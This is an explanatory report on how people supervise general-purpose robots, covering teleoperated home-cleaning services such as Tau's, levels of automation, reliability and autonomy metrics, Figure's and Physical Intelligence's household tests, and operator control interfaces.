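# Human supervision of general-purpose robots: reliability, autonomy and safety

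## Robots, operators and the forms of supervision

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different physical tasks with one body, without a separate program for each task. Most industrial robots are far narrower. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the example of a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Engineers can plan that movement in advance because the frame and the joint do not change. They cannot do this for a kitchen the robot has never entered, so developers train the controller on examples instead, and a trained controller sometimes fails in ways its developers did not foresee. People therefore still watch, instruct, correct or remotely drive most general-purpose robots. The person who does this, on site or from a distance, is the operator.

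Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, opened a home-cleaning service to invited customers in late July 2026, charging $30 for an hour's visit, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Staff bring a humanoid robot to the door, and it vacuums, wipes surfaces, empties bins and clears clutter. It does no outdoor work, climbs no ladders and handles neither medication nor cash, and an adult must stay at home throughout the visit, as PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports. KTVU counted eight robots, most of them used for development. By November Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings and had changed its prices to $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

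"It doesn't know where to vacuum," Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, said of the company's robot in August in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. He added that it does not know how to walk upstairs either. People mostly direct both tasks, and Koch expects to phase out these operators around 2028 or 2029. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the science needs another decade before humanoids can clean homes effectively. Neither man offered measurements in support, and the published coverage contains few. Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that the news report it draws on contained no figures on autonomy.

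Accounts of the operator's role also differ. CBS News describes technicians in virtual-reality goggles who supervise the AI and step in when the robot gets stuck. In ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), Koch describes a much larger role, in which a person operates the robot with assistance from AI. When a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a cleaning, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. According to Newsroom America, Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. That visit suggests the operator has the larger role for at least part of the work, because a robot that can carry on alone is less likely to stall when the operator's equipment fails.

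Both descriptions may still be accurate, each for different chores. Looking at what the software does from one moment to the next helps explain how.

### From camera image to movement

Roboticists call the learned controller a policy. It takes sensor data and an instruction as input and outputs movements. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a model already trained on large collections of images and text. Google DeepMind introduced the name in 2023 with RT-2, which produced arm movements as strings of numbers, much as a language model produces words. The earlier training links the word "sponge" to what a sponge looks like. The model then learns how to bring a gripper to the sponge and close it from recordings of robots at work, because web pages don't contain that information.

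Suppose the instruction is "wipe the counter". One control cycle then runs as follows. The cameras capture an image, and sensors in the joints report where the arms are. The policy turns image, joint positions and words into a short sequence of targets, each of which gives a position for every joint and an opening for the gripper. Simpler and faster controllers drive the motors towards each target in turn. Before the sequence runs out, or as it does, the cameras capture a new image and the cycle begins again. In symbols,

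(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁) = π(oₜ, ℓ)

where π is the policy, oₜ is what the robot senses at time t, ℓ is the instruction, and the a's are the next h movement targets. (Many policies draw the sequence at random from a range of plausible ones, so the same image need not produce the same movement twice.)

If a robot's body accepts 50 targets a second and the policy supplies 50 at a time, each sequence covers one second of movement. A robot that carries out half of each sequence before it looks again goes through two cycles a second, or 7,200 in an hour of cleaning, which is too many for a person to approve individually. Each sequence reaches only a second ahead, so an instruction such as "wipe the counter" stays in force from cycle to cycle, and the policy need not contain a plan for the whole chore. Some developers add a second model that breaks a chore into steps and passes them to the policy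 one by one.

### Four ways to supervise

The forms of supervision differ mainly in where a person enters this cycle and who starts the contact.

Teleoperation is the form of supervision that demands the most of the operator, who controls the robot's movements from a distance and so supplies the actions a in place of the policy. When a Tau robot makes a bed or folds laundry, a human pilot performs the movements and sensors transmit them for the robot to copy, according to Newsroom America. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek report based on Reuters, adds loading the dishwasher, cleaning the toilet and scrubbing the bath to the chores that need a teleoperator. Contact is continuous during a session, so neither side calls the other. Sessions start by appointment. Owners of Neo, a home humanoid from the company 1X, have to book remote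 control in advance through an app, according to a review by the video reviewer Marques Brownlee that The Jerusalem Post covered.

An operator can also leave the movements to the policy and supply goals or steps, which amounts to changing ℓ. The operator starts each exchange, and the robot works until the step is done or a new instruction arrives. *Humanoid robots are coming*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that robots that once needed remote control or painstaking manual programming can now take goals this way. How much labour this saves depends on the size of the goal. "Clean the kitchen" leaves the operator free for much longer than "now vacuum under the table". Koch's remark in August suggests that Tau's vacuuming goals were near the small end, since people were choosing where the robot went. They did so because the robot, as Newsit reports, tended early in training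 to miss patches of floor behind or under tables and chairs.

In a third arrangement, the operator watches the policy work and interrupts when something looks wrong. Because the operator decides from the camera feed when to step in, the robot doesn't need to recognise its own mistakes. The interruption may be a takeover, in which the operator takes control from the policy in the middle of a task, or just a halt. Tau's technicians can put the robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor, according to CBS News. The weak point is the operator's attention, which has to be as sharp after forty uneventful minutes of vacuuming as it was at the start.

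In the last form of supervision, the operator can do other work until the robot's software sends a help request. Gatsby, another San Francisco cleaning service, says roughly that a remote operator may take control when its humanoid meets something it cannot manage, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. That account does not make clear whether the robot sends a request or a person notices the problem on a screen, and the difference is large. On the MIT Technology Review reporter's second visit from Tau, the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over, although the service had a live operator. An operator waiting for a request would have been alerted to a dripping tap only if the software had detected it.

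Real services mix these forms, and some contacts don't fit any of them well. Weave Robotics sells a stationary laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, and New Atlas reports that a remote operator steps in to make the final stage of the fold neat. If that happens with every garment, the handover is a routine part of the job and nobody needs to raise an alarm. The householder is often best placed to see a problem but may have no easy way to contact the operator. Tau has disabled its robots' microphones to protect privacy, so the operator can speak to people in the room but cannot hear them reply. Customers can mark rooms and objects as off-limits, but they do so before the visit.

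### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Engineers worked through much of this long before robots had learned policies. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how people control a distant mechanical arm when signals are delayed. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back. With such a delay, operators make a small movement, wait to see its effect, and then make another, which is very slow. Sheridan and Ferrell proposed giving the distant machine its own computer, so that a person could send a goal and the computer could control the movements.

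Sheridan called this supervisory control. In his definition, a person gives instructions from time to time and continually receives information, while a computer closes the control loop by sensing, acting and correcting without waiting for the person. He divided the person's work into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Under this strict definition, an operator who drives every movement is exercising manual control, and supervisory control begins when the software can continue a movement without the operator. In everyday usage, people also call an operator who drives every movement a supervisor.

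In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater machines, Sheridan and William Verplank arranged the possibilities on a scale of ten levels. Later authors have reworded it slightly. In its best-known wording it runs roughly like this:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
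3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only when its own program selects to do so.
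10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The scale ranks decisions by who controls them, and a cleaning visit involves decisions of very different sizes. A level 6 veto makes sense for a chore such as vacuuming the bedroom, but not for movement targets that follow one another every fiftieth of a second. Supervision by an operator who watches and interrupts is therefore close to level 7 for the movements, with live video in place of a report, even if the operator approved the chore beforehand. The level can also change during a visit. A robot that calls for help may run at level 8 or 9 for most of an hour and drop to level 1 when the operator takes over.

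Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with part of this difficulty in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Automation can be high or low at each stage separately. The ten levels describe mainly the deciding stage, and for the others the three researchers used a simpler range from low to high. (Whether a single number can sum up a robot's autonomy at all is a question for the later discussion of how much to allow.)

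Tau's robot shows why the division is useful. KTVU reports that cameras on its head and both wrists send the operator a continuous view. Software assists with balance and the motors, according to Mugglehead's *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in San Francisco*. By November, Weinzierl was claiming that the robot could vacuum and mop without human help.

| Stage | Making a bed, with a pilot | Vacuuming, if Weinzierl's claim holds |
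|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Mixed: the cameras run automatically, and the pilot's movements determine much of what they show | High: the policy works directly from the sensors |
| Analysing it | Low: the pilot judges where the sheet lies | High for finding the floor; low for off-limits rooms, which the operator has to keep in mind |
| Deciding | Level 1 | About level 7, with an operator watching |
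| Acting | Low for the arms, high for balance | High |

The oddest combination is in the bottom row, where a person makes every decision about the bed sheet and controls every arm movement, while software keeps the robot upright without anyone approving its corrections. The table also resolves an apparent contradiction in the coverage. Newsit lists stairs among the surfaces the robot can move on, but Koch told CBS News that it does not know how to walk up them. A robot's body can be able to climb stairs under an operator's direction even if its policy has not learned to, although this robot and its operator evidently could not manage the reporter's front steps.

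The vacuuming column is less certain. In August people were deciding where the robot vacuumed, and three months later a co-founder said that it worked "without human help". The software may well have improved that quickly. The phrase may also cover only the vacuuming motions and not the choice of room, in which case the deciding stage has barely changed. Finding out which is true would require a log of who controlled what, and for how long.

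### The operator as a source of training data

Tau's operators get the flat cleaned and also produce video that the company hopes to use to build a robot that will not need them. Tau writes of this video on its website, "It is the training data." Customers who want the cleaning must accept the recording.

Direct driving is particularly valuable for this purpose, and the formula above shows why. While the pilot makes a bed, the system can store each camera view, oₜ, beside the movement that a competent person chose at that moment, aₜ. Those are the input and the output that a policy has to learn to connect. Training a policy to reproduce such pairs is imitation learning, and Koch describes it as the first stage of a plan in which the robots later exceed human performance. The other forms of supervision leave thinner records. An operator who gives steps attaches words to stretches of video.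 An operator who watches an hour of vacuuming and never intervenes adds a long recording of the policy's own behaviour and no example of anything better. (How developers learn from the interruptions themselves is a subject for later.)

Supervising a robot and producing its training data can be separate jobs. A technician who only presses a stop button prevents damage to the furniture but teaches the policy very little. Someone who folds towels in a laboratory all day, with sensors on both arms, produces excellent training examples without supervising a robot.

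Tau's recordings probably help to pay for the operator's supervision. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News, so at $30 an hour it would have to clean for nearly 1,700 hours to cover that cost, before Tau paid the operator or the delivery staff. House cleaning in San Francisco costs about $85 an hour on average, according to figures from the consumer site Angi cited by Newsit. Tau states in its terms that recording "is why the service is priced the way it is", as quoted by The Gadgeteer (2026). The operator's supervision stops when the robot leaves the flat, but Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks the company to delete it. Even then, Tau cannot remove what a model has already learned from the footage.

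## What robots complete alone and what supervision adds

Robot companies report reliability using several measures, and the same robot can do well on some and poorly on others. The success rate is the share of attempts that end with the whole task complete, and it means little unless the company also states whether people helped. The autonomy share is the share of working time in which no operator controls the robot. Some companies instead count operator takeovers per hour or per load of laundry, or report throughput, the amount of work finished in an hour. The time between failures is the average stretch of work from one failure to the next. It depends heavily on what counts as a failure, which could be anything from a crooked fold to a stoppage that only a person can clear.

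A short formula links takeovers to the autonomy share. If operators take control λ times an hour and keep it for τ hours on average, the autonomy share is

A = 1 − λτ

At an autonomy share of 96.4%, the operator controls the robot for 3.6% of each hour, or about 130 seconds. That could be a single takeover of just over two minutes, which leaves the operator free to do a good deal of other work, or thirteen takeovers of ten seconds each, which interrupt the operator too often to do much else.

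A better policy can even lower the autonomy share. Suppose a robot folds a garment in four minutes and an operator then spends 20 seconds straightening it. The robot works alone 92% of the time, and together they finish about 14 garments an hour. If a new policy halves the folding time but the garment still needs straightening, they finish nearly 26 an hour and the autonomy share drops to 86%. Time between failures, for its part, flatters slow robots. At a success rate of 99%, a robot that handles 165 items an hour fails about every 36 minutes. At 35 items an hour it would fail about every three hours, merely because it attempts less. (None of these measures counts injuries or near misses. The evidence needed about rare harm is a matter for the discussion of how much autonomy to allow.)

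### Fourteen tasks, rated

*Where Autonomy Works*, written for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), rates fourteen tasks in industry, households and navigation. It considers the best robot at each task, whatever its shape, and excludes machines that follow a script or a remote operator. Rivière and Denain reviewed company demonstrations, deployments, papers and interviews, but ran no trials of their own. They looked for evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is how well a robot copes with places and objects outside its training.

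| Rating | Industry | Households | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | None | Underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | None | None | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | None |
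| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | None |

Robots do well at navigation because small errors rarely matter there. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without harm, but it can't pick up a glass if its gripper misses by that much.

The best result for handling objects is in warehouse picking, where roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that reliability exceeds 99% and may reach 99.9%. A robot that is 99% reliable fails 100 times in 10,000 picks, compared with 10 times at 99.9%. The robots are specialised. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows stock, works in an area without people and calls for a person when it cannot handle an item. Stretch, from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Engineers can also arrange a warehouse to suit these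 machines.

Reliability falls as objects and surroundings vary more. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, claimed that its robot sorted packages with 95% accuracy in an hour of uncut video, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Physical Intelligence, which develops policies for its own and other firms' robots, reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. No robot had completed the whole kitchen task of loading the dishwasher, putting clean things away and wiping the surfaces. Loki Robotics said its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual cases needed teleoperation.

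Rivière and Denain do not regard speed as the main obstacle. They say robots typically take three to ten times as long as people but can work 20 hours a day, or while the householder is out. This argument applies to robots that work unattended. If an operator has to watch throughout, a robot that takes five times as long as a person also takes up five times as much of the operator's time as doing the task by hand would.

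### Napkins, towels and the length of a run

Epoch AI ranks laundry folding only as "validated in lab" in its table, although the Californian company DYNA Robotics already sells it. This is because DYNA's customers mostly need towels and napkins folded, while a household also has sweaters, trousers and sheets.

*A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes a test in which two robots working together took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and put it in a bin. In 24 hours they folded more than 850 napkins at 60% of human speed, with a success rate of 99.4%. Rivière and Denain add that nobody intervened. About five napkins failed, one every four or five hours, but the autonomy share was still 100% because bad folds did not stop the work and nobody corrected them.

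The published speed, 60% of a human's, is harder to accept. The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds or so. At that ratio a person would need about a minute per napkin, which seems long for four folds. Perhaps the speed was measured during a faster stretch of the run, or against a person working slowly.

Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that DYNA's policy, DYNA-1, at first needed frequent human help. It then reached eight hours of autonomy, later 24 hours at limited throughput, and finally 24 hours at high throughput. The robot could therefore work alone all day before it could fold quickly enough to be useful. DYNA attributes the gains to a reward model, software that scores how well a fold is going and so helps the robot recover from errors such as picking up several napkins at once. In a press release on RoboticsTomorrow, the company claims that other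 models often hit errors they cannot recover from after an hour or two. DYNA competes with the makers of those models, but a 24-hour run does test for such failures in a way that a short video cannot.

The commercial evidence covers more work but in less detail. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels at Monster Laundry for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% met the quality standard, so roughly 2,000 did not. This rate covers only the finished towels, and an operator could have helped with any number of those that passed. Heise reports that DYNA's robots run up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, and that the success rate above 99% comes from internal tests.

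### Thirty unfamiliar homes

These results don't show whether a robot's skills transfer to places where it wasn't trained. Figure tested this in September 2026 with Helix 2.5, the policy for its humanoid robot. According to its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robot work in them without any new training or data collected there beforehand.

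Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes Figure's test of a humanoid robot on three household chores. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each toy. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners met to within an inch. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth, with a minute for each pillow and each side. Figure set these rules in advance and gave no credit for partial completion. An attempt counted as a failure if a person intervened for safety, so the success rate includes only chores the robot completed without human help.

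Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The real margin is wider, because each home supplied about fourteen attempts on average, and a low bed or a cramped room would have affected several of them at once.

Figure calls the test zero-shot because the homes, toys, towels and duvets were new to the robot, but it had already learned all three chores from data collected elsewhere. Before that, Figure had trained the model on Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. Figure says in *Introducing Index* that it collects the videos through its own app, after outside vendors failed to supply enough good-quality ones.

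To isolate the effect of Index, Figure trained a second policy with the same design and the same examples of the three chores, but started it from random values. In a blind evaluation, this policy succeeded in 9% of attempts (Леви gives 8.3%). The difference is too large to put down to luck, so the comparison is good evidence that Index helps. It is weaker evidence that Index beats the alternatives, because the second policy had no earlier training of any kind, while Figure's previous policy, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on images and text. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 on one task, and reports that Helix 2.5 matched the older policy's success rate with half as much task data, even though Helix 02 had been trained in the place where Figure tested it.

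Figure ran the whole experiment itself, and Gulf News points out that the results have had no independent peer review. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports Figure's caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes. That is about 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so unless Figure sped the video up a great deal, it can show only some of the attempts.

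Figure also trained four models on increasing portions of Index, with the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest. Each time the data doubled, the model's error in predicting movements it had not seen fell by a predictable amount. A month earlier, Dyna Robotics (2026) had claimed a similar pattern for DYNA-2, a model trained on over a million hours of first-person video of human activity. These results give reason to expect further gains from more video, but they do not show how many more beds a robot will make correctly, because a small improvement in predicted movements may fix many failed attempts or hardly any.

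### The Robot Olympics and the lack of outside tests

Figure varied the homes and kept to three chores. Physical Intelligence did roughly the opposite in December 2025, using tasks it had not chosen. They came from the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list that roboticist Benjie Holson had posted that September, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five events. The tasks include going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key, and cleaning a greasy pan. Holson thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

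Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports gold-medal solutions in three events and silver in the other two. The company fine-tuned a version of its general policy, π0.6, on each task, using under nine hours of data in most cases. A medal requires only that the robot can do the task. Across the tasks, the average success rate was 52% and average progress through a task was 72%. Many failed attempts must have got well into the task, which matters a lot if an operator is available to finish it.

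A comparison model, which started from ordinary image and text training without the robot data, completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. This is a more demanding comparison than Figure's, because the weaker model already had general knowledge of objects and words. Physical Intelligence says it did not do everything it could to raise the success rates. (What further training on a robot's own attempts can add comes later.)

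Both companies graded their own robots. The Penn PAL Lab, a university group, ran one of the few outside tests, described in *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*. The researchers ran a public version of π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy, on a standard research arm in their own workspace, with instructions that included folding a newspaper. They were "largely impressed", but a test of a single arm at a bench is little evidence of how a humanoid would perform in a bedroom. More relevant tests may follow. The newsletter robotsandstartups, in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, described plans with NIST, the American standards agency, for a range of humanoid challenges at a conference in Santa Clara in December 2026.

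### Laundry and parcels with remote staff

The most useful figures for judging supervision come from two businesses that use Physical Intelligence's policies in paid work. Weave, which makes the laundry-folding robot Isaac 0, runs robots in a San Francisco laundromat. Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses. Physical Intelligence (2026) published the two firms' own accounts in February.

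With π0.6, Weave's robot worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Weave's remote specialists handled the rest, nearly five minutes of each hour, intervening to bring garments to a presentable final fold. Much of their work may therefore be finishing folds rather than correcting failures, as in the earlier description of Isaac 0. Weave also compared two versions of π0.6. The version with Weave's own recordings in its early training needed half as many interventions per load as the other and had 42% fewer sequences of missed grasps.

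Ultra's main evidence is a continuous video of a robot packing customer orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Over eight hours, the remaining 3.6% would be about 17 minutes. When the policy has trouble, Ultra's remote staff step in to make sure the order is correct, and their corrections become training data for the next version. Ultra does not say whether the intervention time consisted of a few long interventions or many short ones. It does say that π0.6 means less fatigue for the remote team, which suggests that earlier policies needed help often enough to be tiring.

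RoboHorizon gives Ultra's throughput as 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. At that pace even a half-minute wait for an operator costs more than a whole item. Ultra reports a higher success rate for π0.6 than for its predecessor, π0.5, without stating whether an order that the remote staff rescued counts as a success. One shift is also a small sample, and a company has every reason to film a good one. (Physical Intelligence has since developed π0.7, which comes up again under the question of human-like reasoning.)

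The figures, 96.4% for packing and 92% for folding, do not show that packing is easier to automate. If Weave's staff routinely tidy many garments, they lower the autonomy share even when the robot has not failed at anything serious. Companies with other deployments publish even less about supervision. Market Business News reports that, according to BMW, Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at BMW's South Carolina plant. That is about 72 parts an hour, but the figures do not include how often people had to help.

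### How errors add up over a long task

A chore is a chain of smaller actions, and one failed action can spoil the whole. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the failures are independent, then the probability of completing the task is

P = pⁿ

Ten steps at 95% each succeed together about 60% of the time. At 99% each, they succeed about 90% of the time.

| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
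|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 14 | 49% | 87% | 99% |
| 61 | 4% | 54% | 94% |

Figure's living-room test involves about 14 toys. If the robot tidied living rooms at its average success rate for all three chores, 56%, it must have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. The policy without Index, at 9%, would have handled about 84% of toys correctly. The first robot would then complete the room about six times as often as the second, although someone who watched either pick up a single toy would have trouble telling them apart.

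The last row covers Helix 02. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* includes a video of a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without human intervention. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reports 61 separate actions. To complete such a run nine times in ten, the robot would have to succeed at each action about 99.8% of the time. A single video shows that the robot can complete the task, but not whether it does so nearly every time or did so once in 25 attempts.

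Real robots violate the convenient assumption of independence in both directions. The most important exception is the retry. If a robot misses a toy, sees that it has missed and reaches again, the step fails only when both attempts do. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, the step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all ten steps succeed 97.5% of the time, up from 60% without retries. Weave allows for retries by recording a missed grasp sequence only after two or more misses in a row. Figure reports seeing Helix 2.5 step back, change its stance or walk round the bed to correct a bad fold, but gives no count. It regards this behaviour as one of the main benefits of training on Index.

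Retrying helps only if the robot can detect the failure, the first attempt did no damage, and the second has a fair chance of going differently. A robot that drops a toy can pick it up again, but a dropped wine glass is already broken. Even with a toy, if the gripper slipped because the surface is glossy, it will probably slip again.

Failures can be concentrated in certain homes too. Suppose that every step succeeds in half of all homes, and each step succeeds 90% of the time in the other half. The average is still 95% per step, but the robot now completes a ten-step chore in 67% of attempts overall, and all the failures occur in the difficult homes. An average success rate would then mislead customers in both groups. Errors can also build up within a task, which makes the formula too optimistic. Weave points out that in laundry, one slightly misplaced corner can affect the quality of the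 final fold.

### What an operator adds

An operator gives a failed task another chance. Let p now stand for the probability that the robot completes the whole task alone. Let d be the share of its failures that somebody, or some piece of software, notices in time, and r the share of those that the operator then repairs. The success rate of robot and operator together is

S = p + (1 − p)·d·r

With p = 0.95, d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the robot fails in 5% of tasks. The operator learns of 4% in time and repairs 3.6%, so the supervised success rate is 98.6%. Failures fall from one task in 20 to about one in 71. If the same numbers describe each step of a ten-step chore, the whole chore succeeds about 87% of the time instead of 60%. (What determines d is the subject of the discussion of how robots recognise that they need help.)

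The formula assumes that an operator never spoils a task that was going well, and that a person's presence doesn't make the robot perform worse. It also treats r as a fixed number, although an operator with a minute to spare will repair more than an operator with five seconds.

A high supervised success rate can conceal a poor policy. With a hypothetical operator for whom d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the success rate of Figure's policy trained on Index would rise from 56% to 88%, and that of the policy trained without it would rise from 9% to 75%. The gap would shrink from 47 percentage points to 13, but the operator would attempt a repair in 35% of tasks with the better policy and 73% with the worse one. A customer who sees only tidy living rooms could easily think the two robots were nearly equal, while the company paying the operators would notice the extra work.

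The formula also shows why the chores a service can offer depend on what its operator can repair. At one extreme, the policy has never learned the chore, so p is zero. If an operator is in control from the start, no failure goes unnoticed, and S is simply r, the operator's own success rate through the robot's body. Tau's piloted bed-making works this way. A company can therefore sell a chore before the policy has learned it, as long as people can do it through the robot and an operator gives it full attention.

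For chores that the policy has partly learned, the success rate it needs depends on r. Suppose d is 0.8 and a service wants to complete the task on 95% of its visits. If the operator can repair 90% of the failures noticed, the service can offer any chore that the robot completes alone at least 82% of the time. If the operator can repair only 20%, the robot has to reach 94% by itself. On current evidence, many chores fall between those two figures. Folding jeans, at 75%, is below both but much closer to the lower one.

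The Robot Olympics include tasks that no remote operator could have rescued. Physical Intelligence did not attempt the gold-medal laundry task, turning a dress shirt the right way out, because its robot's gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve. It could peel an orange only by giving the robot a tool, which broke the rules. A remote operator uses the same gripper, so r is zero for the sleeve however skilled the operator is. An operator standing beside the robot could turn the sleeve by hand. Cooking is difficult because, as Rivière and Denain note, its timing makes errors impossible to undo. An operator who takes control after the onions have burned can only start again. A badly folded towel is much easier to fix, because a person can shake it out and let the robot try again.

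## How a person directs a robot or takes control of it

The problems an operator can fix depend heavily on the controls. An operator with a headset and two hand controllers can work a plate loose from a dishwasher rack, but one who can only type a sentence needs a policy that can already do it. Operators mostly use five kinds of control, each of which leaves a different share of the work to the robot. The delays in this table are rough figures for household tasks.

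| Control | What the operator sends | What the robot must still do | Tolerable delay | What the operator can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset and hand controllers | Positions of head and hands, many times a second | Find the joint angles, balance, walk | A few tenths of a second | Poor grasps, tangled cloth, spills within reach |
| Leader arms | Every arm joint angle, about 50 times a second | Follow the angles, and balance if it has legs | A few tenths of a second | Fine two-handed work at a bench |
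| Shared control | Movements that software then adjusts | Estimate the goal and correct the path | Somewhat longer | Insertions and grasps that need a steadier hand |
| Waypoints or grasps | A target position every few seconds | Plan the path, avoid obstacles, control force | Several seconds | A wrong object, a bad grip, a blocked route |
| Spoken or typed steps | A short sentence | Everything the sentence leaves out | Tens of seconds, if the robot can wait safely | A wrong goal, a skipped step |

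### From hand movements to sentences

A headset shows the operator the view from the robot's cameras and tracks the operator's head, while controllers track the hands. Tracking the head and each hand takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, which makes 18 in total, plus any for the fingers. 1X's *NEO*, the product page for the company's home humanoid, lists 75 independent joint movements, 44 of them in the hands. Software on the robot has to determine the movements the operator doesn't specify. An arm with seven joints can hold its hand still while its elbow swings, so an operator who guides the hand into a cupboard may still hit the door with the robot's elbow. The robot also has to keep its own balance. In an early press trial described in Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, even though a person in a headset was directing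 its movements.

Leader arms remove the ambiguity about the elbow. The operator moves a pair of small arms jointed like the robot's, and each robot joint copies the angle of its counterpart. Tony Zhao and colleagues published a cheap and influential version, ALOHA, in 2023. It sends 14 numbers, one for each joint and gripper on two six-jointed arms, 50 times a second. When Zhao's team cut the rate to five times a second in a small user study, people took about 60% longer to thread a cable tie and to separate stacked cups. Philipp Wu and colleagues built a similar device, GELLO, the same year and found that volunteers worked faster and more reliably with it than with virtual-reality controllers. Leader arms don't control the legs, so they are less suited to a humanoid that has to walk round a bed.

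Under shared control, the operator still moves the robot's hand, but software adjusts the movement first. One simple version blends the two:

a = (1 − α)·a_operator + α·a_software

Blending averages the operator's command with the software's, using a weight α that runs from 0, where the operator has full control, to 1, where the software does. The software estimates what the operator is reaching for and raises α as the estimate becomes more certain. In 1993 Louis Rosenberg tested a related idea, software guides that work like a ruler held against a pencil, and reported that they improved operators' performance by up to 70%. Blending can fail because the average of two good movements may be a bad one. If the operator steers to the left of a vase and the software steers to the right, the blended path leads into the vase.

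Software can help more with grip, which often has to be adjusted before an operator could react. An object that slips free falls about 20 centimetres in a fifth of a second. According to Al Bayan's *بأوتار صناعية.. «1X» تطور يداً روبوتية تنافس حركة الإنسان*, 1X says that NEO's fingers measure pressure, sideways force and the point of contact, and that the robot can tighten its grip when an object starts to slip. An operator could then choose which glass to lift while the robot controls how firmly to hold it. These are company claims about hardware, and Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, cautions that impressive hands still need reliable autonomy before they can do everyday chores.

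An operator can also choose waypoints or grasps instead of moving the robot continuously. The operator might mark a cup handle in a picture and choose an angle of approach, and software then plans a path for the arm. A still picture is often enough, so the method works over poor connections. The 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest run by the American defence research agency, tested this. Inside the mock disaster site, the organisers interrupted the fast connection for up to 30 seconds at a time and left a permanent link of only 9,600 bits a second. ALOHA's joint commands alone would need more than that, at 16 bits per number. Three teams still completed all eight tasks, including turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall, and the fastest took over 44 minutes. Cloth is harder to handle this way because it changes shape as soon as the gripper pulls on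 it, so the next marked point may have moved.

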